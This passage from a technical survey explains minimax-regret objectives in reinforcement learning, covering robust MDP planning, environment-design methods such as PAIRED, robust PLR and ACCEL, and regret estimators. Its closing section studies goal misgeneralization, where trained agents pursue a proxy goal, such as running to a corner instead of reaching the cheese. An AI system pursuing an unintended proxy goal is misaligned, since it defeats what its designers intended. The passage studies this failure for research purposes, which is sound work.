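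| Careful | 80 | 0 | 5 | 20 | 80 |
| Cautious | 140 | 10 | 0 | 80 | 140 |
| New | 0 | 70 | 5 | | 70 |

The firm switches from careful to fast driving, although it doesn't choose the newly added policy. Critics consider this irrational, because nothing about careful or fast driving has changed. The average-case objective and maximin never reverse the order of two policies when another is added, since they score each policy only by its own returns.

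A defender of minimax regret can reply that the new policy shows how high a return is possible on a normal road. If its return there is below 130, careful driving remains the best choice. Between 130 and 170 fast driving is best, and above 170 the new policy is best. As this return rises, the choice shifts towards policies that do well on normal roads. Adding a policy that is not the best in any environment does not change the regret of the other policies.

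In reinforcement learning, the comparison covers every policy the agent could follow, so nobody can manipulate the result by changing which policies are listed. But the best achievable return in an environment is often unknown, so designers estimate it from the best policy they have found. The policy chosen by minimax regret can then depend on how thoroughly they searched for policies in each environment.

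### Rare environments and unknown probabilities

Under minimax regret, the firm would choose careful driving even if only one road in a million were icy. It would give up 20 on nearly every trip to avoid losing 50 on the rare icy road.

The argument for ignoring probabilities is that the resulting guarantee holds for all of them. For every distribution $p$ over contexts,

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p}[J^*(c)]-\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p}[J(\pi,c)]\;\le\;R(\pi)$$

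because an average of regrets cannot exceed the largest one. Whatever the frequencies of the three road conditions, careful driving earns on average at most 20 less than a driver who always knows the condition in advance. For fast driving the shortfall can reach 50, and for cautious driving 80.

This is a good reason to use minimax regret when the firm doesn't know the probabilities, but not when it does. Partial knowledge can also change the choice. Suppose the firm knows only that at most a tenth of roads are icy and at most a hundredth are blocked. The average regret of fast driving is then at most $0.1\times50+0.01\times5=5.05$, while that of careful driving can still be 20. A firm that minimizes the largest average regret consistent with this knowledge should drive fast.

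Several policies can also tie under minimax regret. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that tied policies may perform very differently in common environments, while the environments with the highest regret may be rare. If every policy had to guess at an unmarked fork and so had a largest regret of 50, fast and careful driving would tie. The firm could then choose between them by average return.

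### Tossing a coin before a single trip

The earlier mixture of fast driving (probability 2/7) and careful driving (5/7) cuts the largest expected regret from 20 to about 14.3, but it is hard to accept if the firm will make only one trip. The vehicle will then drive either fast or carefully, and if it drives fast on an icy road, the regret is 50.

However, expected return already averages over chance events such as skids, and the coin toss is another. A firm that sends out 700 vehicles on the same day can have 200 drive fast and 500 carefully, which keeps its average regret per vehicle to at most 14.3. If the firm makes a single trip and cares about the regret after the coin has landed, it should consider only deterministic policies, the best of which is careful driving.

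Randomizing also weakens the example of the unchosen policy, because the best mixture now uses the new policy some of the time. With the policy that returns 160 available, the best mixture uses it with probability 8/15 and careful driving with probability 7/15, for a largest regret of 37.3. But the best mixture can still depend on a policy it never uses. If the firm instead discovered a policy that returned 130, −60 and 0, the best mixture would never use it, yet the probability of driving fast would rise from 2/7 to 5/7.

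### Why regret breaks the Bellman recursion

In a single known MDP, regret has its own Bellman equation. Let $V^*(s)$ be the best achievable value of state $s$, and let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ there and acting optimally afterwards. The equation that Rigter and colleagues derive for costs becomes, for discounted rewards,

$$\mathrm{reg}^\pi(s)=\sum_a\pi(a|s)\Big[V^*(s)-Q^*(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,\mathrm{reg}^\pi(s')\Big]$$

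The difference $V^*(s)-Q^*(s,a)$ is the return lost by taking action $a$ in state $s$ instead of an optimal action, and a policy's regret is the expected discounted sum of these losses.

Rigter and colleagues then let an adversary maximize the bracket separately for each state and action, as in robust value iteration. They claim this gives the exact minimax regret for sa-rectangular sets, but a small example contradicts the claim. A driver can stay on a motorway, which returns 8, or turn off towards a fork with a left and a right lane. Each lane returns 20 if clear and 0 if jammed. The adversary chooses the two lanes' conditions independently, and there is no discounting.

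The policy of turning off and taking the left lane has a maximum regret of 20, which occurs when the left lane is jammed and the right one is clear. A higher regret is impossible because all returns lie between 0 and 20. The recursion nevertheless gives 28. At the fork, the adversary jams the left lane and clears the right one, so going left loses 20. At the start, it jams both lanes, so leaving the motorway loses 8. The recursion adds the two losses, although the right lane cannot be both clear and jammed.

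This conflict does not arise under maximin. A jam can only lower the agent's return, so the adversary does best by jamming the same lanes at every step. Under regret, the condition of the right lane also affects the best achievable return. If the right lane is clear, going left is a mistake, but leaving the motorway is the correct decision. Rectangularity lets the adversary choose each lane's condition separately, but it must keep each choice the same throughout the calculation.

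The error can lead to a worse policy. The recursion gives 28 for either lane and 12 for the motorway, so a planner who relies on it stays on the motorway. If the driver turns off and tosses a coin at the fork, the true largest regret is 10. The recursion's adversary sees which lane the coin selects before choosing the conditions, so the planner sees no benefit in tossing it. The recursion still gives an upper bound on the largest regret, since its adversary could use the same model at every step.

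There is probably no fast, exact algorithm for minimax regret. Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026) prove in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* that, with sa-rectangular sets, even checking whether a deterministic policy's largest regret stays below a threshold is coNP-hard. Finding the best memoryless randomized policy is both NP-hard and coNP-hard.

One of their examples also shows that checking only the extreme models is not enough. An attempt fails with an unknown probability $x$ between 0 and 1, and success is worth 1. After a failure, the agent can give up and earn nothing, or try again two steps later. With $\gamma=0.5$, the second attempt is worth a quarter as much as the first. The regret of giving up is

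$$\frac{1-x}{1-x/4}-(1-x)=\frac{x(1-x)}{4-x}$$

This is zero at $x=0$, where no attempt fails, and at $x=1$, where trying again is useless. It is largest at $x=4-2\sqrt3$, or about 0.54. By contrast, a planner with a rectangular set needs to consider only extreme models to find the lowest return of a fixed policy.

### Planning with unknown rewards or sampled models

The earliest work on regret in uncertain MDPs assumed that only the rewards were unknown. In *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes* (2009), Xu and Mannor defined parametric regret as the gap in performance between the best strategy chosen after the true parameters are known and the strategy chosen before. According to Russel, they showed that minimizing the maximum parametric regret is NP-hard.

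Minimizing the maximum regret is easier if the set of possible rewards has few corners. With known transitions, a policy's return is linear in the rewards, so its regret is convex in them and reaches its maximum at a corner of the set. A planner can solve the MDP once for each corner and then use a linear program to find the policy with the smallest maximum regret. But 20 rewards that each vary within their own interval already give more than a million corners.

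Rewards can be unknown when they depend on a user's preferences. Dennis and colleagues describe how Regan and Boutilier used minimax regret to decide which questions to ask the user. A policy's largest regret limits how much the policy could improve if the true rewards were learned, so further questions are not worth asking once that regret is small.

Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues (2013), in *Regret based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, allow both rewards and transitions to be uncertain. They sample complete models, compute the best return in each, and use a mixed-integer program to find one policy with a small maximum regret over the sample. Because each sampled model is complete, the method preserves dependencies between the uncertain values in different states. A small sample may miss the model with the highest regret, so they draw more models than they need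 and keep a subset whose optimal policies differ widely.

The program becomes slow on larger problems. In Rigter and colleagues' tests, it found no solution within 600 seconds to a medical problem with 20 levels of health, seven days and 15 sampled models. Ahmed and colleagues also proposed a faster approximation, which compares each action's immediate reward with the highest immediate reward available in the same state. This approximation can be badly wrong when actions have delayed effects. If one action earns 1 now and nothing later, while another earns nothing now and 10 later, it assigns the first a regret of 0 instead of 9.

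Rigter and colleagues' own approximation requires the adversary to keep the same model for $n$ steps at a time. Increasing $n$ makes the calculation slower, but it improved the policies in their experiments on disaster rescue, medical treatment and an underwater glider. With larger $n$, their policies had lower regret than those of the mixed-integer program. This is possible because the program was limited to deterministic policies that depend only on the current state, whereas their policies could also depend on the time step.

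Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, prove that finding the best deterministic policy without memory is NP-hard for a finite set of models. On benchmark problems, their exact search algorithm still proved optimality far more often than earlier methods. They also study the case where the designer prepares several policies and picks one when the true model becomes known shortly before deployment. Adding a second policy always gave the largest reduction in regret. In the road example, preparing both fast and careful driving would cut the largest regret from 20 to 5.

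### Improving on an existing policy

A hospital or factory often already has a policy in use and wants to replace it only with something better. Ghavamzadeh, Petrik and Chow (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, compare a new policy with this baseline $\pi_B$ instead of the best policy for each model:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{T\in\mathcal U}\;\big[J(\pi,T)-J(\pi_B,T)\big]$$

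Keeping the baseline gives an improvement of exactly 0. The solution is therefore never worse than the baseline under any model in the set.

A comparison of the two policies should use the same model for both. Suppose the baseline returns 50 under one model and 90 under another, while the new policy returns 60 and 100. The new policy is better by 10 under each model, but a planner who required its lowest return to exceed the baseline's highest would reject it, because 60 is less than 90.

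This problem is also NP-hard, but it becomes a robust MDP if the transition probabilities for the baseline's own actions are known exactly. The baseline's return is then the same under every model, so the policy with the highest worst-case return also has the highest guaranteed improvement. Ghavamzadeh and coauthors use this assumption for one of their approximations. It is most plausible when the baseline has been used long enough to produce plenty of data about its own actions.

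When policies are judged by their guaranteed improvement over a fixed baseline, an environment where no policy can do well may again determine the choice. Suppose the delivery firm already drives cautiously. Switching to careful driving would gain 60 on a normal road and 10 on ice but lose 5 on a blocked road, while switching to fast driving would lose 40 on ice. The firm keeps the cautious policy because every alternative does worse on at least one type of road.

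## Learning minimax-regret policies by choosing training environments

The planning methods for minimax regret need a list of models and the best return in each, but a simulator can have far too many environments for that. Even a small maze with 169 free tiles and up to 50 walls has more layouts than any program could list.

Unsupervised environment design (UED) replaces the calculation with training. The developer supplies a simulator with free parameters, such as the positions of walls, but no distribution over them. A policy learns on a stream of levels, the UED term for contexts, while a second player continually chooses the levels based on what the policy can and cannot do.

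### A game between a policy and a chooser of levels

The policy is always trained to get a high return on the levels it is given. The chooser's payoff determines which overall objective this training serves. If the payoff is constant, the chooser can pick levels at random, which is domain randomization. If the payoff is the negative of the policy's return, the game leads to maximin, and if it is the policy's regret, the game leads to minimax regret.

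In the regret game for the road example, the chooser picks a normal road with probability 5/7 and an icy one with probability 2/7, so fast and careful driving both have an average regret of about 14.3. The policy uses the mixture of fast and careful driving described earlier, which also has a regret of about 14.3 on each road. Neither player can gain by changing only its own choice, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The chooser never picks the blocked road, whereas a chooser that minimized return would always pick it.

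Dennis and colleagues prove that this framework covers almost any sensible decision rule. A policy totally dominates another if its lowest return over all levels is above the other's highest. Suppose a ranking of deterministic policies in a finite problem respects total domination and treats policies with the same certain outcome as equal. Then it is equivalent to ranking the policies by average return over a distribution of levels that may depend on the policy. Changing the distribution can give a policy any score between its lowest and highest returns.

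### PAIRED: a second agent as the yardstick

Regret depends on the best achievable return in a level, which nobody knows in advance. Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second learning agent. Their method, Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED), trains three networks: the protagonist, which is the policy the designer wants, the antagonist, and a generator that builds levels. Each round has four steps:

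1. The generator builds a level. In a maze, it places the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 walls, one at a time.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play several episodes in that level.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the generator and the antagonist to raise this estimate, and the protagonist to lower it.

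The generator gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both agents fail and the difference is zero. It does best with a maze that the antagonist solves and the protagonist doesn't, and its reward is higher when such a maze is easy. With the reward of $1-0.9\,M/T$ described earlier and a limit of $T=250$ steps, an antagonist that reaches the goal in 25 steps gets 0.91, while one that needs 200 gets 0.28. This rewards the generator for proposing the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails, and harder ones once the protagonist has learned it.

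Using the antagonist's best episode to estimate regret works in a deterministic maze, where one success proves that success is possible. It can overestimate regret when outcomes depend on luck. Suppose the protagonist drives carefully on ice for a return of 70, and the antagonist drives fast, which returns 100 or −60 with equal probability. In five trips, the antagonist will almost certainly have at least one return of 100, so the estimated regret is 30, even though the protagonist's true regret is zero because driving fast returns only 20 on average.

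Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist is a minimax-regret policy if the three networks are in Nash equilibrium and the antagonist and generator are jointly a best response to the protagonist. The antagonist and generator then act as a single player in a zero-sum game against the protagonist, so the minimax theorem applies.

The minimax-regret guarantee requires the generator and antagonist to optimize jointly. Suppose the generator builds only impossible mazes and neither agent ever moves. The antagonist can't gain by learning to move, because the goal is out of reach, and the generator can't gain by opening a path, because the antagonist wouldn't take it. This is a Nash equilibrium, even though the protagonist is useless. Without coordination, the theory guarantees only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every level.

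Something similar happened in practice with a version of the generator that filled the grid tile by tile. The solved mazes had shortest paths of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the version that Dennis and colleagues adopted. They suspect that the tile-by-tile generator began by producing mostly impossible mazes, from which none of the networks could learn.

### The first maze results

In the 2020 experiments, agents trained on 15-by-15 grids and saw only a 5-by-5 patch around them. Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with domain randomization and with a minimax adversary, which used the same kind of generator but trained it to minimize the protagonist's return. They then tested the agents on human-designed mazes, with five training runs per method and ten trials per run.

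| Test maze | PAIRED | Minimax adversary | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

All three methods did well on the easiest test, an open grid with few walls, but their results differed in mazes that required long detours. Randomly placed blocks rarely form corridors, and the minimax adversary could minimize the agent's return by walling off the goal. The percentages are rough because each method had only five runs.

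A second experiment used the simulated hopper, with an adversary that applied torques to its joints. Once the minimax adversary could use torques as strong as the hopper's own, it drove the return to zero and kept it there. The PAIRED adversary kept the task feasible, and policies trained against it performed better with new masses and friction.

### Keeping the levels with the highest regret

Training a generator is itself a hard reinforcement learning problem, since it makes dozens of choices before it gets any reward. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, showed that a generator that never learns can do better. Their method, robust prioritized level replay (robust PLR), produces levels at random and keeps the ones with the highest estimated regret in a buffer. At each round, it does one of two things:

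- It draws new random levels, runs the policy in them without updating it, estimates the regret, and adds a level to the buffer if its estimate is high enough.
- It draws levels from the buffer, trains the policy on them, and updates their regret estimates.

Regret estimates go out of date as the policy changes. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) explains that the probability of replaying a level therefore depends on both its estimated regret and the estimate's age.

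The original PLR also trained on the new random levels. Dropping these updates throws away data, but it removes a pull towards average-case performance. Let $p$ be the share of training levels that come from a regret-maximizing chooser, with the rest random, and let returns lie between $B^-$ and $B^+$. Jiang and colleagues prove that at equilibrium the policy's largest regret exceeds the smallest possible by at most

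$$2\,(B^+-B^-)(1-p)$$

With returns between 0 and 1 and $p=0.5$, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. Only at $p=1$ does it disappear.

In the road example, suppose the random levels follow the usual frequencies of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. If the chooser supplies less than about 21% of the training trips, driving fast has the best average return even when all of the chooser's trips are icy. The policy then learns to drive fast, and its largest regret is 50 instead of 14.3. Above that share, the chooser can compensate for the random trips by picking ice more often.

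In the mazes, robust PLR solved significantly more test levels than domain randomization or the original PLR after the same number of policy updates. Well before 250 million training steps, both versions of PLR also surpassed the results Dennis and colleagues reported for PAIRED after 3 billion.

Jiang and colleagues also trained agents to drive on random race tracks and tested them on 20 recreated Formula One circuits. Robust PLR beat the original PLR with half as many policy updates. PAIRED did worse than domain randomization because its generator found simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, and the protagonist drove badly even on easy tracks. Domain randomization did fairly well, probably because a driver earns reward all along the track and random curves sometimes include hairpin bends.

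### Editing levels instead of waiting for good ones

A random generator rarely produces a long, winding maze, so robust PLR finds fewer useful levels as the policy improves. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, which adds an editing step. After training on a level from the buffer, ACCEL makes a few random changes to it, such as adding or removing a wall. It then runs the policy in the edited level without training, and keeps the level if its estimated regret is high. In the maze experiments, levels start as empty rooms and gain walls over thousands of edits.

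The method assumes that similar levels have similar regret. A single edit often breaks this assumption, since one added wall can make a maze impossible to solve, but the buffer discards the failed edits.

ACCEL's agents solved 53% of random 51-by-51 mazes, far larger than anything in training, compared with 25% for robust PLR, while the other methods failed. In a second domain, where a two-legged walker had to cross rough ground, pits and stumps, ACCEL reached close to 75% of the best possible score, almost three times robust PLR's score. In a version with fewer terrain parameters, it solved 44% of stump courses against 4%, but only 12% of the most difficult mixed courses against 1%. When Parker-Holder and colleagues tested the two changes separately, editing helped in both domains, while starting from simple levels mattered more for the walker.

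All these tests measure success on selected levels the agent had not seen. They are good evidence that regret-based training generalizes better than training on random levels, but they don't show that the policies have low worst-case regret. Showing that would require searching for the level where a policy's regret is highest and for the best return achievable on that level.

### What the guarantee assumes

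The proofs for PAIRED, robust PLR and ACCEL apply to a policy at equilibrium with a chooser that maximizes exact regret over every possible level. None of them proves that training reaches this equilibrium, as Jiang and colleagues stress for their own method. In practice, training stops after a fixed number of updates, the regret is an estimate, and a buffer can contain only levels that the generator or the editor has produced.

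The two players may also never settle on fixed strategies, as with the robot and the wind in the section on deep networks. In the road example, the chooser can send a fast policy onto ice until it learns to drive carefully, then onto normal roads until it speeds up again. A buffer that mixes old and new levels dampens such cycles but may not stop them. Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, ran ACCEL and their own method once each for 45,000 updates in the mazes. The performance of both oscillated after it had apparently converged.

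Monette and coauthors (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, prove convergence for a version of the game in which the chooser's payoff is strongly concave. Adding a bonus for spreading probability over many levels makes the payoff strongly concave. The chooser then always has a single best mixture of levels, and that mixture shifts gradually as the policy changes. But a neural network's return is not a concave function of its parameters, so this kind of proof can generally guarantee convergence only to a point where small changes no longer help, which may be far from the minimax-regret policy.

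### When regret cannot be reduced

Training can produce a poor policy even when regret is computed exactly and training converges perfectly. Beukman and colleagues illustrate this with two T-shaped mazes. The goal is at the left end of the crossbar in one and at the right end in the other, but the agent can't see it. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for choosing the wrong end.

Regret compares the agent with a policy that knows the level, and the best such policy gets a return of 1 in each T-maze. An agent that tosses a coin to decide which way to turn gets an average return of 0, so its regret is 1 in both mazes. An agent that always turns left has a regret of 0 in one maze and 2 in the other. No policy can get its largest regret below 1, and Beukman and colleagues call this remaining regret irreducible.

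The set of levels can also include ordinary mazes, in which the agent can see where it is going and earns 0.9 for reaching the goal. Regret in these mazes can't exceed 0.9, even for an agent that never leaves the start. Once the agent tosses a coin in the T-mazes, the chooser therefore picks each T-maze half the time and never picks an ordinary maze. The agent can't improve in the T-mazes, so it stops learning, even if it could still improve in the ordinary ones. Its policy is already a minimax-regret policy, as is one that also solves every ordinary maze. Beukman and colleagues call this problem regret stagnation.

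Their remedy is to solve a series of games:

1. Find a minimax-regret policy and note which levels the chooser uses.
2. Fix the policy's behaviour after every sequence of observations and actions that can occur in those levels.
3. Remove those levels and find the policy with the smallest largest regret over the rest, changing only the behaviour that is still free.
4. Repeat until every level has been used in some round.

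The result is a Bayesian level-perfect minimax-regret policy. Beukman and colleagues prove that its maximum regret over all levels is still the lowest possible. Each round leaves regret unchanged on the levels from earlier rounds and never raises the maximum regret on the rest, because keeping the previous policy is always an option. An agent following the policy also acts as if it held beliefs about which level it was in and updated them by Bayes' rule. In the example, an ordinary maze looks different from a T-maze, so the second round can teach the agent to solve it. If the two looked identical for the first few steps, the agent would have to keep its T-maze behaviour for those steps, even if that raised its regret in the ordinary maze.

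Minimizing the largest regret afresh after every observation can lead to high regret measured from the start, as another example from Beukman and colleagues shows. An agent must bet \$100 on which of two levels it is in, after seeing a signal that is right 99% of the time. Betting on the signal wins \$98 on average, for a regret of \$2 in both levels. But an agent that minimizes its largest regret afresh after the signal ignores the probabilities and considers only that both levels are still possible. It would toss a coin to protect itself against either, and its regret measured from the start would be \$100.

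Their training algorithm, ReMiDi, runs robust PLR several times, each time with a new buffer. A level can't enter a new buffer if everything the agent experiences in it could also have happened in a level from an earlier buffer. When only part of an episode overlaps with earlier levels, ReMiDi updates the policy on the rest. The algorithm therefore needs a way to tell which experiences are possible in which levels. Beukman and colleagues could compute this exactly in their environments, but a designer usually can't.

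Robust PLR trained almost entirely on T-mazes when T-mazes and ordinary mazes were equally common, and ReMiDi solved more of the ordinary test mazes. In another test, the agent had to pull the correct one of 64 levers. When the answer was hidden, the reward was 10 or −10, so even the best guesser had a regret of about 19.7. When the answer was visible, the reward was 1 or −1, so regret was at most 2. Robust PLR trained almost only on the hidden version and failed the visible one, while ReMiDi got every visible answer right. Both methods guessed equally well when the answer was hidden.

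A third test mixed a walking task with levels where the robot had to guess an arbitrary action for a reward of 10,000 or −10,000. These are the mean returns on undisturbed walking over ten runs:

| Method | Ant | Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust PLR | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
| Minimax return | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

Beukman and colleagues built these environments to have a lot of irreducible regret, and they acknowledge that irreducible regret has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. They also left domain randomization out of these comparisons, which can't stagnate in this way because half of its mazes would have been ordinary.

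### How good are the regret estimates?

Beukman and colleagues computed regret exactly in the mazes because a program can find the shortest path. In most environments, a buffer has to rank levels by estimated regret, and if the estimates are poor, the agent trains on the wrong levels. Jiang and colleagues tested two scores that don't need PAIRED's second agent. Both use the critic's prediction $V(s_t)$ of the return from the state at time $t$.

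The maximum-return score, which they call MaxMC, treats the highest return so far in a level, $R_{\max}$, as the best achievable:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big(R_{\max}-V(s_t)\big)$$

The other score, positive value loss, measures how much better an episode went than the critic predicted, and counts disappointments as zero:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T}\max\Big(\sum_{k=t}^{T}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\delta_k,\;0\Big)$$

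Here $\delta_k$ is the critic's temporal-difference error at step $k$, and $\lambda$ is a weight between 0 and 1. If $\gamma\lambda=1$, the inner sum equals the return from time $t$ minus the prediction $V(s_t)$.

Suppose success in a maze earns 0.8, the best possible return, and failure earns 0. Let $p$ be the policy's success rate, and assume for simplicity that the critic predicts the correct average return, $0.8p$, throughout the episode. If the policy has succeeded at least once, the maximum-return score is $0.8(1-p)$, which equals the true regret. Positive value loss is $0.8(1-p)$ after a success and 0 after a failure, so it averages $0.8\,p(1-p)$.

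| Success rate $p$ | True regret | Maximum return | Positive value loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (solvable, never solved) | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither score can detect a solvable level that the policy has never solved. Positive value loss also gives nearly the same score to a level the policy almost always fails and one it almost always solves. The maximum-return score seems much better at distinguishing these levels, but only after enough attempts for the policy to get a good return, and it can be inflated by lucky returns, as PAIRED's estimate can.

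Errors in the critic also distort the scores. If the policy solves a maze every time but the critic still predicts 0.5, both scores are 0.3, although the true regret is zero. Positive value loss would rank that maze above one that the policy solves half the time.

This fits what researchers have found in practice: both scores favour levels with a high success rate. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, credit the finding to Rutherford and coauthors, who proposed in *No Regrets* (2024) to stop estimating regret. Their method, Sampling for Learnability, generates many random levels, measures the policy's success rate $p$ in each, and trains on those with the highest $p(1-p)$. This product is largest at a success rate of 50% and zero for levels that the policy always solves or always fails.

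Measuring $p$ takes many more episodes than computing the other scores. A level with a true success rate of 5% has about a 60% chance of showing no success in ten attempts. The method also loses the minimax-regret guarantee, because its chooser no longer maximizes regret. And a high score doesn't prove there is anything to learn. An agent that guesses in the T-mazes succeeds half the time, so those mazes get the highest possible score. Ordinary mazes with a 50% success rate would tie with them, so training would not neglect the ordinary mazes completely.

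Cho and colleagues added two terms to positive value loss. The first is the error of a network that predicts the next observation, which they include because an agent that misjudges the dynamics will also misjudge the value of its options. The second, co-learnability, measures how much training on a level reduces the difficulty of the levels replayed in the next round. Their method ranks levels by the combined score and otherwise follows ACCEL.

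After 10,000 updates, this method's mean success rate on 12 unseen mazes was 22% higher than ACCEL's in relative terms, with about 6% more computing time. It also did better than ACCEL did after 20,000 updates, and took 13.8 hours instead of 26.6. Removing terms one at a time showed that the prediction error made the levels harder sooner, and that co-learnability helped only alongside it. Both terms have weaknesses. Prediction error stays high in levels with random events, however well the agent plays. Co-learnability, as defined, gives the same credit to all levels used in the same training round.

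Mead and colleagues object to positive value loss because it rewards pleasant surprises, whereas a hard level should mostly produce disappointments. Their alternative, maximised negative advantage, looks for the most promising point in an episode. In a deterministic level with an accurate critic, the agent could have repeated its actions up to any time $t$ and then continued as usual, so

$$\text{regret}\;\ge\;\max_t\Big[\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k r_k+\gamma^tV(s_t)\Big]-V(s_0)$$

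Suppose the critic predicts 0.3 at the start of a maze and 0.7 once the agent has picked up a key, but the agent then wanders off and fails. Ignoring discounting, the agent's regret is at least 0.4, the difference between the two predictions. With $\gamma\lambda=1$, positive value loss would be zero for that episode, because the agent's return never exceeded the critic's predictions. The full score averages differences like the 0.4 over the whole episode and over different numbers of steps ahead.

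This bound relies on the critic, which may overestimate the value of a maze where the goal is unreachable. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero for any level that the policy has never solved. This removes impossible levels but also solvable ones that are still too hard for the policy, so the problem in the first row of the table remains.

They combine the score with a new generator for large environments where random levels are rarely useful. In a maze with keys and locked doors, for example, the agent can usually walk round the door, and only a few random layouts force it to fetch the key. Their generator builds the maze while the agent explores it, adding only the parts that are about to come into view. It receives a reward for each part, based on the score the agent accumulates before the generator adds the next part, instead of a single reward for the whole maze. The generator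 therefore gets faster feedback on each choice and doesn't build corners that the agent never visits.

Mead and colleagues report that their score improved every UED method they tried, and that the new generator's advantage over replay methods grew with the size of the environment. The approach works only if the agent sees only part of the level at a time. The generator can also choose what lies around a corner after the agent has decided to turn it, like the dynamic adversary in a robust MDP, whereas the minimax-regret guarantee assumes that the level is fixed in advance.

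## When rare environments decide which goal is learned

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays capable in new environments but acts as if it had a goal its designer did not intend. In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. In 2022, Langosco and coauthors trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts that when the coin was moved to random places, the agents still got past the obstacles but ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

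"Run to the right" was a proxy goal, one that leads to much the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Which goal the agent learns can therefore depend on a few unusual environments where the two conflict. Abdel Sadek and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether minimax regret uses such environments better than the average-case objective does.

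### Two theorems about approximate training

The main example is a mouse searching a maze for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. The intended goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy is to reach the corner. In an ordinary level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal, so training there never discourages an agent from pursuing the proxy optimally. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best return under the intended goal. These levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment levels, and the rest are ordinary.

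The opening section's theorem about the average-case objective assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1, that training may end at any policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and that $\alpha\le\varepsilon$. Training may then end at a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and has an average return there more than $\beta C$ below the best possible. The proof uses a policy that follows the proxy everywhere. This policy loses nothing in ordinary levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. In deployment, it loses more than $C$ on a share $\beta$ of levels.

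The theorem about minimax regret needs no condition on $\alpha$. It assumes that the policy can observe which level it is in, and that training brings its maximum regret within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable. Such a policy can act optimally in every level, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is zero. The trained policy's regret is therefore at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and its average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best for any deployment distribution over those levels. This bound excludes the proxy policy if $\varepsilon\le C$. Conversely, any policy that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best under every distribution is an approximate minimax-regret policy.

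Suppose the cheese is always 20 steps away. Reaching it earns 0.98 with the discount factor of 0.999 that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used. A mouse that goes to the corner and stays there earns 0.98 in ordinary levels and 0 in distinguishing ones. Let the optimization error be $\varepsilon=0.02$.

| Distinguishing levels in training | Average training loss of the corner policy | Share of distinguishing levels a policy can fail and stay within 0.02 |
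|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | All |
| 1% | 0.010 | All |
| 3% | 0.029 | 68% |
| 10% | 0.098 | 20% |

If 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing, the corner policy loses 0.88 in deployment. A policy within 0.02 of minimax regret must reach the cheese in about 98% of attempts in every level, however rare the level was in training.

The same $\varepsilon$ is much harder to achieve in training under the theorem about regret, because it limits the loss in every level instead of the average loss. A learner that can get within 0.02 of the best average may be unable to get within 0.02 of the best in every level. The theorems establish which policies each objective allows, but only experiments can show how close training comes to optimizing that objective.

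### Maximin allows the failure too

The worst-case objective may not exclude a corner-seeking mouse, even though the mouse earns nothing in distinguishing levels. If a wall cuts off the cheese in a single level, maximin ranks all policies equally, as it did with the locked door. Less extreme levels have a similar effect. If the best possible return in the hardest level is 0.3, earning more than 0.3 elsewhere does not improve a policy's worst-case return. In the other levels, a maximin policy could therefore reach the cheese in 31% of attempts and go to the corner in the rest.

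Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained agents against an adversary that chose levels to minimize the agents' return. In the cheese-in-the-corner task, about 80% of the levels in the adversary's buffer were unsolvable for most training mixtures, compared with about 18% of randomly generated ordinary levels. The agents did badly even in ordinary levels, probably because they almost never received a reward. The experiment shows that this kind of training can fail completely, but it does not show a capable agent pursuing the wrong goal, which is the failure described in the theoretical argument.

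### Three grid-world tasks

The main experiments used 13-by-13 mazes with randomly placed walls. Distinguishing levels made up between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 of the generated levels, with 0% and 100% as comparisons. The main evaluation used only levels from the distinguishing generator.

| Task | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Proxy goal | Share at which domain randomization succeeded |
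|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys, even unneeded ones | About 10% |

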